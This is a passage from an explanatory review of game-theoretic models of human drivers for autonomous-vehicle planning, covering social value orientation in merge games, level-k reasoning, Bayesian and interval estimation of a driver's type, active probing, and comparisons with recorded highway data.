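By yielding, T gives up 2 so that M can gain 4. In general, T yields when tan φ is greater than T's loss divided by M's gain, so tan φ is the most T will give up for each unit M gains. At 45° this limit is 1, and T yields whenever doing so helps M more than it hurts T. The same driver can therefore yield at one ramp and hold its speed at the next. If T has a heavy trailer and loses 5 instead of 2 by slowing down, the threshold rises to 51.3°, and a prosocial T holds its speed.

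Buckman, Pierson and colleagues, in *Intersection Coordination of Mixed Autonomous and Human Vehicles with Heterogeneous Social Preferences* (2019), applied the same rule to waiting times. In their simulation, a central computer gives cars time slots at an intersection in order of arrival, then swaps neighbours in the queue if both cars score higher on g afterwards. A car at 0° never accepts a longer wait, while a car at 45° accepts one if the other car would save more time than the first would lose. The average wait was 5.25 seconds with no swaps, 4.94 seconds when every car was individualistic and 4.07 seconds when every car was prosocial. The simulation shows how much consideration for other drivers could reduce the average wait, but the researchers chose the angles themselves, limiting them to between 0° and 45° as the realistic range for traffic.

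Drivers who care only about themselves will sometimes yield. In the merge table, if M has already committed to the gap, an individualistic T yields because yielding is worth 2 and a crash −10. T's braking is a sign of concern for M only if T could safely have kept going. Schwarting and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that social preferences are necessary to explain ordinary courtesy, on the grounds that purely selfish drivers would never brake for a car turning left across their path.

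### How common each type is

Schwarting and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which about 50 percent of people are prosocial and 40 percent individualistic. Liu and colleagues' data come from 8,021 participants, mostly students, in 31 countries and regions. On the slider measure, 55.8 percent were prosocial, 41.6 percent individualistic and 2.7 percent competitive. The shares depend on who takes part. In *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022) sampled a representative Dutch panel and found that 67 to 76 percent were prosocial or altruistic, depending on the month.

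The measured share of each type also depends on the test. The same 8,021 people took the triple-dominance measure, in which each item offers a prosocial option (such as 480 each), an individualistic one (540 for oneself and 280 for the other) and a competitive one (480 and 80). Among those whom this test could classify, 13.7 percent were competitive, five times the slider's figure. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the slider's design, because competitors and individualists prefer the same point on four of its six lines. The distinction also matters on the road. Both types hold their speed in the merge, but when T loses nothing by letting M in, an individualist is indifferent and a competitor closes the gap.

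M cannot plan a merge from these shares alone. Suppose M must commit before seeing what T has chosen, and that prosocial and altruistic drivers yield while all others hold. M should then go only if more than 71 percent of drivers yield. The share in the international student sample is below this threshold, and the share in the Dutch panel is above it in some months and below it in others. M would do better to learn about this particular T, which the next section covers.

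Even a questionnaire score for T would not show whether T would hold or yield, because the slider's angle and the φ in the driving formula are on different scales. Someone who followed the formula exactly would choose an end of every line (except where two weights balance) and could get only a handful of scores. Any φ between 0° and 22.4° produces a score of 7.8°, and any φ between 23.2° and 45° produces 37.1°. A T with a score of 37.1° might have a φ of 25° and hold, or a φ of 30° and yield. Real scores also bunch up in this way, with peaks near 8° and 35° in the Dutch panel.

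The formula also cannot represent people who want equal outcomes. Murphy and colleagues point out that earlier tests mixed up this motive with the wish for a high joint total, and they added nine optional items to separate the two. In the merge, both motives favour yielding, which gives the higher total (6 against 4) and the smaller difference (2 against 4). But if M were in a great hurry and gained 9 from going first, yielding would leave a difference of 7. A T who cares about the total would then be keener to yield, while one who cares only about equality would switch to holding, so no single φ describes both drivers.

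### How the weights change the equilibrium

In the calculation above, T chose and M responded. If both choose at the same moment, T's concern for M does not change the two Nash equilibria with definite choices. At any angle from 0° to just below 90°, T still does best to yield if M goes and to hold if M waits, so go/yield and wait/hold both remain equilibria. But a T above 26.6° prefers go/yield, as M does, which removes the conflict between them. If M is considerate as well, the conflict can return in reverse. Once M's angle exceeds 63.4°, M prefers wait/hold, and each driver would like the other to go first.

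The third equilibrium, in which both drivers randomise, does shift, and surprisingly, a more considerate T leads to fewer merges. M goes 20 percent of the time when T is individualistic, but only about 10 percent (3/29) when T is prosocial. This is because M's probability of going has to leave T indifferent between yielding and holding, and a T who also counts M's losses in a crash is willing to yield at a smaller risk.

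At the trajectory layer, where drivers choose from a continuous range of positions and speeds, some combinations of SVO angles can leave a game with no equilibrium. Calderone and Oishi (2024), in *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria of Two Player Quadratic Games*, analysed games in which each player's cost is a quadratic function of both players' actions. If each player chooses a single number, each player's best response is a straight line when plotted against the other's choice, and the equilibrium is where the two lines cross. Changing the SVO angles tilts the lines. At some angles they may become parallel, so that no equilibrium exists, and at nearby angles they cross extremely far away. Calderone and Oishi worked out when the same thing happens in games with many actions. It can happen even when both angles are between 0° and 90°, so that each player is trying to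 help the other.

Their main example has two agents whose paths cross at right angles. Each agent's objective penalizes effort and deviation from its planned path, and rewards distance from the other agent. When both agents' social preference angles are 22.5°, they move almost as selfish agents would. But their movements grow without limit as both angles approach about 38° or 57°, on either side of the prosocial 45°.

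A stripped-down version with similar numbers shows why. Two agents start 1 metre apart, and each moves outwards by x metres. An agent's cost is 20x² for its own shift, minus 6 times the square of the distance between them. If both have the same angle φ, the equilibrium is

x = 3(1 + tan φ) / (4 − 6 tan φ).

Selfish agents each move 0.75 metres. At 22.5° they move 2.8 metres, at 30° they move 8.8 metres, and at 33.7° the denominator reaches zero. Agents that care about each other add the other's preference for more distance to their own and give less weight to their own detour. When one agent moves, moving further also becomes more attractive to the other.

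The result is a warning to engineers who adjust φ to make a planner more polite, not a prediction about traffic. Real drivers don't value distance without limit, and lane edges would stop them long before 8.8 metres. Calderone and Oishi note that the problematic angles are hard to spot without this kind of analysis, and that designers could run into them by accident while trying different degrees of cooperation.

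### What a single angle leaves out

The formula handles shared rewards badly. In a crash, T and M each lose 10. For a competitive T at −45°, the two losses cancel out, so a crash is worth 0, while yielding is worth −1.41. The formula implies that this driver would rather crash than let M in, as would a driver at any angle from −90° to about −40.6°. At 45° the losses add up to −14.1, compared with −10 for an individualist, so the formula also implies that a prosocial driver is more averse to crashes than an individualist.

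One remedy is to move safety out of the weighted terms. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Interaction-aware Evaluation Method for Highly Automated Vehicles*, use

reward = shared safety + cos φ · own other rewards + sin φ · the other driver's other rewards.

Every driver then loses 10 in a crash, whatever their angle, and the competitive T yields to an M that has already committed. The modeller still has to decide which rewards the drivers share, because a near miss might frighten one driver much more than the other.

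In their paper on *SocialDriveGen*, a system for generating simulated traffic, Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) raise two further objections. One is that a single angle cannot distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one. A selfish driver cares about their own safety and comfort but not about other people's, whereas a reckless driver cares little about either. The angle sets only the ratio between the two weights, so it cannot make both small.

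Tian and colleagues also object that the usual formula has T weigh the whole of M's reward, including the part that depends on M's goal. They argue that T generally cannot observe that goal, and can realistically care only about things it can infer, such as M's safety and comfort. In the merge, if 3 of the 4 points that M gains by going first come from reaching its destination sooner and only 1 comes from a smoother merge, T has 1 point to weigh against its own loss of 2. The threshold then rises from 26.6° to 63.4°, and a prosocial T no longer yields.

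This objection is weaker at a ramp than elsewhere, because a car indicating at the end of a slip road obviously wants to merge. T doesn't know whether M is late for work, but it can reasonably assume that M has about as much to gain as other merging drivers. Schwarting and colleagues' model makes this kind of assumption, using rewards learned from recorded human driving. The objection is stronger when the goal itself is hidden, for example when a car on a motorway may or may not want the next exit.

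*SocialDriveGen* answers both objections with a second parameter:

reward = w · (cos φ · own safety and comfort + sin φ · other's safety and comfort) + own goal

The paper writes w as λ, but this λ is not a precision parameter. A reckless driver has a small w, so the driver's own goal dominates. A selfish driver has a larger w and a φ near 0°. The other driver's goal does not appear.

Tian and colleagues varied w and φ in scenes based on the Argoverse 2 driving dataset, with the surrounding cars set to w = 1 and φ = 0°. Two cars came within four seconds of a collision in 67.3 percent of scenes at φ = 0°, 63.6 percent at 45° and 72.7 percent at −45°. This is the expected order, but the evidence is weak. Every percentage in the comparison is a multiple of 1/55, which suggests about 55 scenes, so the results at 45° and −45° would differ from the result at 0° by only two or three scenes. The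 effect of w was much clearer. Lowering it from 1 to 0.3 raised the cars' score for reaching their own goals from 0.37 to 0.69. The two parameters were not fully independent, because changing φ from 0° to 45° also raised that score, to 0.48. The traffic was generated, so these results show that the parameters can produce varied driving, but not whether real drivers differ in these two ways.

### Drivers with a reasoning level and an angle

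Reasoning level and SVO answer different questions about T. The level determines what T expects M to do, and the angle determines how T values the result. A model can therefore include both, and Wang and colleagues built one in 2021 to test automated vehicles. They simulated a single merge, with the automated vehicle under test on the ramp and a modelled driver on the main road. The modelled drivers were of three kinds:

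1. A level-0 driver keeps a constant speed whatever the merging car does.
2. A level-1 driver best-responds to a level-0 merging car, which accelerates steadily to 28 metres per second (about 100 km/h) without regard to anybody else. This driver's angle is always 0°.
3. A level-2 driver best-responds to a level-1 merging car, and can have any angle from 0° to just under 90°.

As in the earlier simulators, reinforcement learning produced the best responses one level at a time. At level 2, the program also received the angle as an input, so a single trained policy covered the whole range of angles.

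The angle first appears at level 2 because a level-1 driver cannot make a level-0 merging car's journey better or worse, except through a crash, and safety is a separate term. The level-0 car drives the same way whatever happens. A level-1 merging car reacts, so a level-2 driver can help or hinder it.

T's angle matters in the simulation because M reacts to T. In the merge table, a level-2 T under the "keep going" rule assumes that M will wait. M then earns 0 whether T yields or holds, so T holds at every angle below 90°, however much it cares about M. In the simulation, M adjusts its speed along the whole ramp and T can anticipate this, so T's choice settles who goes first.

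Unlike CHARMS, this model can separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of caring about the other driver. Its range of angles includes 0°, which represents a selfish driver, so comparing selfish drivers at levels 1 and 2 shows the effect of reasoning, and varying the angle at level 2 shows the effect of caring.

Three simulated encounters started with the same positions and speeds but had different outcomes. In one, a level-0 merging car accelerated regardless, and the driver on the main road slowed down to let it in. In another, a level-1 merging car held back, and a cooperative level-2 driver sped up to leave room behind. A planner that treats every acceleration as hostile would misread this driver, who accelerated out of consideration.

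In the remaining encounter, the same level-2 driver met an automated car that followed fixed rules and predicted that others would keep a constant speed. The level-2 driver slowed down to let it in, but the automated car did not recognise this because it had no model of a driver who might yield. It accelerated, then coasted, then braked hard, and the two cars collided after each had tried to give way.

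Wang and colleagues then searched for all the conditions under which a rule-based car would crash. With level-1 drivers on the main road, failures took up about 8.5 percent of the space of possible tests. With level-2 drivers, they took up about 0.7 percent of a larger space, which included the angle as well as the starting position and speed. A set of 400 randomly chosen tests against level-2 drivers found no failures, while a search that used earlier results to choose the next tests covered a little under half of the failure region. The modelled drivers were not fitted to real people, so these figures don't estimate crash rates on an actual ramp, but they show that a car's apparent safety can depend heavily on which types of driver it meets in testing. The figures are broken down by level and not by angle, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference came from social preferences.

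## Estimating a driver's type during the interaction

The share of prosocial drivers in the population does not settle whether M should go, but T's own driving on the approach gives some indication of T's type. An autonomous car can use it by running a loop as the two cars converge:

1. List candidate types, such as SVO angles of 0° and 45°, and give each a starting probability.
2. Predict what a driver of each type would do next.
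3. Observe what the other driver does.
4. Raise the probability of the types that predicted this well, and lower the others.
5. Plan with the new probabilities, carry out the first part of the plan, and return to step 2.

These probabilities are the car's belief about the other driver. Step 4 usually follows Bayes' rule:

new belief in a type = old belief × probability that this type would act as observed, divided by the sum of the same product over all types.

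### One update in the merge

Suppose again that T's choice settles who goes first, and that T's precision λ is 1. For a prosocial T (45°), yielding is worth 4.24 and holding 2.83, so the quantal formula gives a probability of yielding of 0.80. For an individualistic T (0°), yielding is worth 2 and holding 4, and the probability is 0.12. If M starts from even odds and sees T yield once, its belief that T is prosocial rises to

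0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.87.

If T holds, the belief falls to 0.18.

Now suppose T will face the same choice again and M must commit before seeing the result. The table shows what going is then worth to M. Waiting is worth 0.

| T so far | Belief that T is prosocial | Chance that T yields next | Value to M of going |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet observed | 0.50 | 46% | −3.5 |
| Held once | 0.18 | 24% | −6.6 |
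| Yielded once | 0.87 | 71.6% | 0.02 |
| Yielded twice | 0.98 | 79% | 1.06 |
| Known to be prosocial | 1 | 80% | 1.26 |

A belief of 0.87 barely gets M past the 71.4 percent threshold, because even a prosocial T holds in one case out of five at this precision. If M begins with only a 20 percent belief that T is prosocial, M needs to see two yields instead of one.

With the same numbers, an M that always knew T's type would go when T is prosocial and wait otherwise, earning 0.63 on average instead of 0. Watching T once is worth only 0.01, and watching twice is worth 0.35. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, measured this kind of gap for lane changes on a simulated freeway by comparing a planner that knew every driver's hidden parameters with one that assumed all drivers were the same. They found a significant difference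 in performance, which is the most that any estimator could gain in their simulation.

M learns nothing about T's type before the cars interact. While M is still far down the ramp, T's speed doesn't affect M, so a prosocial T and an individualistic T are equally likely to drive on. Seeing T drive on therefore leaves M's belief unchanged.

The SVO formula introduces a small error into this estimate. It gives a 45° driver's own reward a weight of 0.71 instead of 1, so at the same λ it predicts more mistakes from this driver, even on an empty road. If keeping speed is worth 4 to T and slowing down 1, a 0° driver is predicted to keep speed 95 percent of the time and a 45° driver 89 percent. Even with nobody around for T to be considerate to, thirty observations of T keeping speed would lower M's belief that T is prosocial from 50 to 13 percent.

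Engineers also have to decide what counts as one observation. Sensors record T's position many times a second, so if T lifts off the accelerator once, the car may be slowing down in ten frames. If the program treats each frame as a separate choice to yield, the odds that T is prosocial reach about 200 million to one from a single decision.

### Scoring a whole path

T either yields or holds in the merge table, but a real driver eases off by some amount over several seconds, so an estimator for real driving has to score a path. Schwarting and colleagues used two likelihoods for this.

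The first is based on distance. For each candidate angle, the program computes the trajectory that a driver with that angle would follow, and measures how far the actual trajectory is from it. The likelihood falls with the distance d along a bell curve:

likelihood ∝ exp(−d² / 2σ²).

Suppose a prosocial T would drop back 4 metres over the next two seconds, an individualistic T would not drop back at all, and the real T drops back 3 metres. The real T is then 1 metre from the prosocial prediction and 3 metres from the individualistic one. With σ at 2 metres, M's belief that T is prosocial rises from 0.5 to 0.73. With σ at 1 metre, it rises to 0.98. σ expresses how closely drivers are expected to follow the predicted path, so its effect is much the same as that of λ. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) applies the same bell curve to acceleration, which its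 program calculates from the change in velocity between two observations.

The second likelihood is based on how far the total reward of the driver's trajectory falls short of the best available. It uses the maximum-entropy model from inverse reinforcement learning, with the SVO-weighted reward g summed over the trajectory for each candidate angle. On a nearly empty road, T loses almost no reward by drifting back 3 metres, so the drift is weak evidence under the second likelihood, while the first counts all 3 metres. In a tight gap, a deviation of half a metre can reduce the reward substantially, and the second likelihood is more sensitive to it. But computing the second likelihood requires knowing how steeply the reward falls away from the best trajectory, whereas the first requires only the best trajectory itself.

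Either way, the program has to predict what a driver with a given angle would do, which depends on what everyone else does. Schwarting and colleagues compute a Nash equilibrium between the cars' trajectories. Letting the simulated drivers respond to each other in turn could take too many rounds, so the researchers combine the drivers' separate optimisation problems into one, using conditions that any optimum must satisfy. The autonomous car has its own angle, which its designers can fix or vary with the situation, for example by making the car more competitive during a merge.

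A test of the estimator simulated a merge in which the other driver's true angle was 80°, close to pure altruism. At first the cars hardly affected each other, and the estimate was inaccurate and very uncertain. As the autonomous car neared the end of its lane, the cars began to affect each other strongly, and the estimate quickly reached the true value with high confidence. After the merge, the uncertainty grew again and the estimate drifted away from 80°.

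The renewed uncertainty suggests that the method gives old evidence less weight over time or allows the angle to change, because plain Bayesian updating with a fixed angle would have left the belief unchanged after uninformative observations. Either approach helps when drivers change their minds. Schwarting and colleagues also let the angle vary over time when they applied the model to recorded merges. But the car cannot rely on the estimate once the interaction is over. The estimate also became accurate late, when the autonomous car was already running out of lane.

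In a second simulation, an autonomous car had to turn left across oncoming traffic. Two egoistic drivers kept going, as the planner had predicted. A third, altruistic driver slowed down, and the autonomous car turned through the gap.

*SocialTraj* (2025), a trajectory predictor, also updates its belief about SVO as an encounter unfolds, but gives more weight to the most informative moments of the recent past. In a merge recorded on the I-80 freeway in California, its estimates started near 0° for both cars. This starting point is cautious because it avoids risky decisions based on an optimistic view of the other driver. The recorded drivers' true SVO angles are unknown, so the example shows that the estimates change along with the cars' speeds, but not whether they are correct.

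### Planning with a belief over reasoning level and precision

How much M should learn from one yield depends on λ, which the worked example fixed at 1. If T's λ is 0.3 instead, the two types behave more alike, and one yield should raise M's belief that T is prosocial only to 0.63. An estimator can avoid fixing λ in advance by making it part of the driver type. Dai, Bae and Isele (2023) did this for quantal level-k drivers in *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions*, where each candidate type combines a reasoning level with a precision λ.

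Calculating a level-2 driver's behaviour from scratch takes too long during driving. Dai and colleagues therefore calculated in advance, for each level, the total reward a driver can expect from each action in each situation. During driving, the program looks up these values and applies the quantal formula with any value of λ. An earlier planner stored complete policies for particular values of λ, which took more memory and required retraining for each new value.

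The car must then act without knowing the other driver's type. Decision theorists call this a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which the planner sees part of the situation and has only a belief about the rest. Here the planner sees the positions and speeds of the cars, while the other driver's level and precision are hidden. An exact solution is out of reach, so Dai and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many short imaginary futures. In each one, the program

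1. picks an action for the autonomous car, favouring actions that have scored well or that it has rarely tried;
2. draws the other driver's response from the quantal policies, weighted by the current belief;
3. updates the belief as if that response had really happened;
4. repeats this up to four steps ahead and adds up the rewards.

When time runs out, the car takes the initial action with the best average result across its simulated futures. It then observes the real response and discards the simulated futures that did not match it.

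Step 3 lets the planner account for information it will soon receive. Edging towards the next lane while leaving room to back out can score well, because the planner can continue if the other driver yields and retreat otherwise. A planner that kept its present belief throughout the search would undervalue this option.

To run in real time, the program models only a 40-metre stretch of two lanes and treats at most two neighbouring drivers as reasoners. It assumes that all other drivers keep a constant speed.

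### Estimating a driver's own priorities as well

T may yield out of concern for M, or just because T dislikes driving close behind another car. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction*, try to distinguish these explanations by estimating each driver's own priorities together with their SVO. Drivers in this model can value a safe distance from the car ahead, a short journey, and low effort, which means keeping to one lane at a steady speed. The model uses seven patterns of weights: each goal alone, each pair, and all three equally. Combining these with a competitive, egoistic or prosocial orientation gives 21 types. Pure altruists add only one more type, because they ignore their own goals.

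Modelled drivers don't know how other drivers weigh the three goals, so they assume equal weights. This is a simple answer to the objection in *SocialDriveGen* that drivers cannot observe each other's goals.

In the model, each driver chooses among up to 225 trajectories lasting six seconds, and trajectories with higher rewards are exponentially more likely. The program starts by treating all 22 types as equally likely. For each type, it calculates how probable the car's next observed position was by adding up the contributions of all the trajectories that could have led there, allowing for random disturbances in the car's motion. A neural network trained to imitate the model makes these calculations fast enough to use while driving.

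In one simulated merge, the autonomous car had not yet identified the other driver as altruistic, so it slowed down and began to merge behind the other car. The altruistic driver noticed and slowed down too. Within about a second and a half, the autonomous car's estimate of the driver's type shifted to "altruistic", and it broke off the merge, sped up, and joined the lane ahead of the other car. In the 2021 simulation by Wang and colleagues, a similar misunderstanding ended in a collision.

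Li and colleagues then used naturalistic data from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They replaced each of 75 drivers who had merged from a ramp with a simulated autonomous car that started from the same position and speed. It merged successfully every time, in under 5 seconds in 64 cases, and generally faster than the human had. But the surrounding cars only replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the new car, so the test does not show that the planner can get other drivers to make room for it. In one case, the autonomous car took a space that a driver on the motorway had made for the merging human by changing lanes.

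A third test used reactive traffic in the driving simulator CARLA. The autonomous car merged successfully in all 200 runs, 50 for each of four settings of how likely other drivers were to yield. Even when that likelihood was set to zero, the car merged by looking for gaps, so the success rate is weak evidence that estimating SVO helps. Li and colleagues did not report results with the estimator switched off, which would have been a better test.

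On 6,774 recorded trajectories, the estimator's average error in predicted position stayed below 4 metres for forecasts of up to nine seconds. When it had a longer history of the driver, the errors varied less and the worst ones were smaller.

The planner's handling of risk is more worrying. It rules out a manoeuvre only if a collision is more likely than not. The reward for any remaining manoeuvre depends on how close it brings the car to its destination, and drops to zero if there is a crash. Under this rule, a plan with a 40 percent chance of a crash can beat a safe one if its progress score is more than two-thirds higher. In the merge table, M should wait whenever the chance of a crash exceeds 29 percent. A more accurate belief would not correct this, because the fault lies in the value the planner assigns to a crash.

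### Narrowing an interval

*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) estimates a driver's type without assigning probabilities. The type is a driving style, ω, between 0 and 1, which sets how much a driver values saving time compared with avoiding hard acceleration and braking. A driver with a high ω is aggressive. ω is neither a reasoning level nor an SVO, because it considers only the driver's own time and comfort.

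Predictions come from evolutionary game theory, which describes strategies that spread when they do better than average. If p is the probability of a strategy, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × (payoff of this strategy − payoff of the alternative).

A pair of strategies is evolutionarily stable if small deviations from it die out. Liu and colleagues prefer evolutionary stability to Nash equilibrium because it describes gradual adjustment by drivers who are not perfectly rational. More than one pair can be stable, though. In the merge table, go/yield and wait/hold are both stable, but the equilibrium in which both drivers randomise is not.

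The estimator starts with the whole interval from 0 to 1 and takes its midpoint, 0.5. It predicts whether a driver with this style would accelerate or yield, and then checks the change in the driver's speed. If the reaction contradicts the prediction, the program removes the part of the interval that could have produced the prediction. Suppose that only drivers with ω above 0.4 would accelerate. The estimator predicts acceleration, but T slows down. The interval shrinks to between 0 and 0.4, and the new estimate is 0.2. (One passage in the paper describes the direction of this change the other way round, but the algorithm and the definitions of the strategies imply this version.)

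The method is easy to follow, but it cannot reverse a mistaken exclusion. If T slowed down because of a car ahead, the program permanently excludes the higher values, even if T blocks every later attempt to merge. A Bayesian estimator would recover as contrary evidence accumulated. Liu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that a driver's style is fixed and that drivers don't act at random. The generalised cognitive hierarchy, discussed with the recorded traffic, also uses sets of possible types instead of probabilities.

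In the simulated merges, five cars on the main road followed a standard car-following rule. Aggressive drivers left a gap of about one second to the car ahead, and conservative drivers about two. In the first scenario, the autonomous car sped up to test an aggressive driver, who accelerated half a second later to keep it out. The autonomous car revised its estimate and merged in front of a more conservative driver further back. When the driver it tested was conservative, it merged ahead of that driver. When all five were aggressive, it kept slowing down until it could join.

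Over 100 runs of the first scenario, neither the new planner nor one of three other game-theoretic planners had any collisions. The other two collided in 1 and 6 percent of runs. The main-road cars had a smoother ride with the new planner. Their average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) was 0.25 m/s³, compared with 0.31 to 0.42 m/s³ with the other planners. The simulated drivers differed in the gap they preferred, not in ω, so the test can show that the estimator ranks aggressive drivers above conservative ones, but not that it finds the correct value of ω.

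### Nudging to see what happens

Waiting for T to reveal its type may take too long, especially if the cars are not yet interacting. M can speed this up by provoking a reaction. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, worked out how a car could plan such probes. Their simulated autonomous car could test whether another driver was attentive or distracted by nudging into the driver's lane, braking slightly in front of them, or creeping forward at an intersection. An attentive driver would react, while a distracted one might carry on as before.

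The planner scores a probe by the expected reduction in uncertainty about the driver's type. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ b log b, where b is the belief in each type. With even odds between two types, the entropy is 1 bit. If M nudges and T has to choose between yielding and holding, the entropy falls to 0.55 bits after a yield and 0.68 bits after a hold. A yield has a probability of 46 percent, so the expected gain is about 0.38 bits. If M stays on the ramp and T does not react, the gain is zero. A planner that maximised only this gain would provoke people constantly, so Sadigh and colleagues added a reward for the car's ordinary goals, including avoiding collisions, and chose the balance between the two by experiment.

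In the simulations, active probing gave more accurate beliefs about the driver than passive observation in every situation. Passive observation sometimes classified distracted drivers as attentive, or the reverse. Probing also did better in a study with human drivers.

Dai and colleagues added a similar information reward to their tree search and compared versions with and without it. In the first set of tests, the other drivers followed the quantal level-k model with a λ of 1, 3 or 5, and the estimator had to identify their reasoning level. A belief counted as correct if it gave the true level a probability above one half. With one other driver, the belief was correct in 85 to 87.5 percent of runs with the information reward and 80.5 to 81 percent without it. With two other drivers, it was correct in 82.5 to 83.9 percent of runs with the reward and 79.3 to 80.9 percent without it. Passive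 observation was therefore usually enough to identify the level, and probing raised the share of correct beliefs by 3 to 7 percentage points. Giving the program more time to search made little difference. Dai and colleagues did not report how well the program estimated λ.

In the second set, the autonomous car had to change lanes before reaching a stopped vehicle. The surrounding cars used a car-following rule and yielded in half of the runs. The comparison planner predicted the other cars' movements with a neural network but never signalled its intent to change lanes. Each cell covers 50 runs and lists the average time to merge, the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, and the percentage that ran out of time or space.

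| Cars in the target lane | With information reward | Without information reward | Comparison planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 s; 2%; 0% | 7.0 s; 6%; 4% | 20.1 s; 0%; 0% |
| 2 | 7.5 s; 4%; 2% | 9.0 s; 12%; 8% | 24.7 s; 2%; 0% |
| 6 | 10.2 s; 8%; 6% | 12.6 s; 12%; 10% | 31.5 s; 4%; 16% |

Each planner completed 139 lane changes over all 150 runs. The probing planner was much faster and did better in dense traffic, but it collided 7 times while the comparison planner collided 3 times, and a collision is a far worse failure than running out of time.

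Dai and colleagues suggest that the version without the information reward did worse because it estimated reasoning levels less accurately. But the cars in this test had no reasoning level to estimate. The reward may instead have helped by encouraging the car to move half a metre towards the next lane early, which prompted cooperative drivers to make room.

Probing is also riskiest with distracted drivers, the ones a nudge is meant to identify, because they are the least likely to react in time. It can leave other drivers worse off even when nothing goes wrong. If T slows down for a nudge and M then stays on the ramp, T's payoff in the merge table is 1 instead of 4. Sadigh and colleagues left open how willing people would be to accept being probed.

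Later planners have tried to control the danger. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu, 2026) limits the average cost of the worst outcomes. In its best-performing set-up, the program simulates 100 possible futures, and the car may not probe if the average cost of the worst five is above a set limit. An average over all 100 could hide a rare but serious crash among many harmless outcomes.

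They ran their planner and three others 500 times each on a lane merge. Theirs succeeded in 96 percent of runs and took 2.0 seconds on average, while the others succeeded in 82 to 92 percent and took 4.7 to 6.8 seconds. At an intersection without signals, it succeeded in 94 percent of runs, compared with 78 to 88 percent for the others. It also drove closer to other cars, leaving an average gap of 7.6 metres in the merge, compared with 8.1 to 9.8 metres for the others. Its failures, some of which were crashes, occurred in cases such as dense, fast traffic, where the car had little opportunity to probe.

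Probing does not guarantee better driving. The planner from *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), which probes without any explicit limit on risk, outperformed passive learning in that paper's simulations but was the slowest and least successful of the four planners in the merge. A planner that limits risk but never probes succeeded more often (87 percent compared with 82) and merged about two seconds sooner.

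A probe can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In one of Chakravarty and colleagues' example merges, the planner's belief about the other driver moved from "aggressive" to "neutral" and then to "cooperative" as the autonomous car kept pushing to merge. At the intersection, the other driver yielded after taking the car's small movements as a commitment to cross first. The planner influences drivers deliberately, as well as learning about them. But a driver who gives way under pressure is not necessarily considerate, and may behave differently towards a car that does not push.

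Human drivers may be probing as well. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) models a driver whose reward has separate terms for self-interest, pride, inquiry and beneficence. A driver motivated by inquiry might edge forward just to see how the other car responds. An estimator whose only types are "prosocial" and "individualistic" could easily misclassify this driver as individualistic.

### When the simulated driver obeys the model

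In many of these tests, the simulated driver followed the same model that the estimator used. Schwarting and colleagues set their simulated driver's SVO to 80°, and Sadigh and colleagues' simulated drivers maximised the rewards that the estimator assumed. The same is true of Dai and colleagues' accuracy test and Li and colleagues' altruist. These tests show whether an estimator can recover a value that the researchers set. An estimator that fails such a test is unlikely to work on people, but passing it does not show that people have such a value.

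The probabilities from Bayes' rule always add up to 1, so they don't show when all the candidates are wrong. Suppose T is prosocial but has a lorry close behind and holds three times in a row to avoid braking. Starting from even odds, M's belief that T is prosocial falls to 1 percent. Checking how well the individualistic type fits would not reveal the mistake, because an individualistic T holds 88 percent of the time and M would expect three holds. Once the lorry has gone, M will still expect T to hold. A similar error can arise when T's behaviour reflects a reasoning level that the model leaves out.

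Some of the tests avoided this circularity by using drivers from outside the model, such as the rule-following cars in Dai and colleagues' lane-change tests. These cars have no reasoning level or SVO, so the tests can show whether the planner works with unfamiliar drivers but not whether its estimates are right. Checking the estimates requires a driver whose type is known, which in simulation generally means one built from the model.

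Real drivers may also change while the car is estimating their type. Dai et al. and Sadigh et al. both assume that a driver's type stays fixed during the encounter. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* makes a similar assumption and suggests that future planners should learn how people adapt. Chakravarty et al.'s simulated drivers do react to probes, but always predictably. A real driver might make room when the car first nudges toward the gap, see it hesitate, and close the gap when it tries again.

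## Recorded traffic: do reasoning levels fit?

Nobody knows the reasoning level of a driver in recorded traffic, so researchers test level-based models indirectly. They work out what a driver at each level would do in the situations a real driver met and compare that with what the real driver did. The result depends heavily on what they count as agreement and on which other models they compare the level-based models with.

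### Trained levels against highway recordings

Yildiray Yildiz's group at Bilkent University, which had helped to build the three-lane highway simulator, later compared its trained drivers with the real ones in the US 101 recording. In *Stochastic Driver Modeling and Validation with Traffic Data* (2019), Albaba, Yildiz and colleagues trained drivers at levels 1 to 3 on a simulated five-lane highway with up to 125 cars. Their level-0 driver is much like the one in the earlier simulator, but accelerates when there is room. The group had already used the US 101 recording to decide which distances count as "close" (under 11 metres) and "far" (over 27 metres).

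Albaba and Yildiz (2020), in *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, let each driver observe up to nine neighbouring cars instead of five. With three categories of distance and three of relative speed for each car, and five possible lanes, a driver can distinguish 3¹⁸ × 5, or about 1.9 billion, situations. That is too many for a table with a value for every action in each situation, so Albaba and Yildiz used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward of each action. They trained the levels one after another, as in the earlier simulators, and each level took about 20 hours. A second version of the network received exact distances and speeds instead of categories.

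The comparison with the recordings handles one driver and one situation at a time:

1. Find every moment when the driver was in that situation, and count how often the driver chose each of seven actions (keeping speed, accelerating or braking gently or hard, and moving left or right).
2. Take the model's probabilities for the same seven actions.
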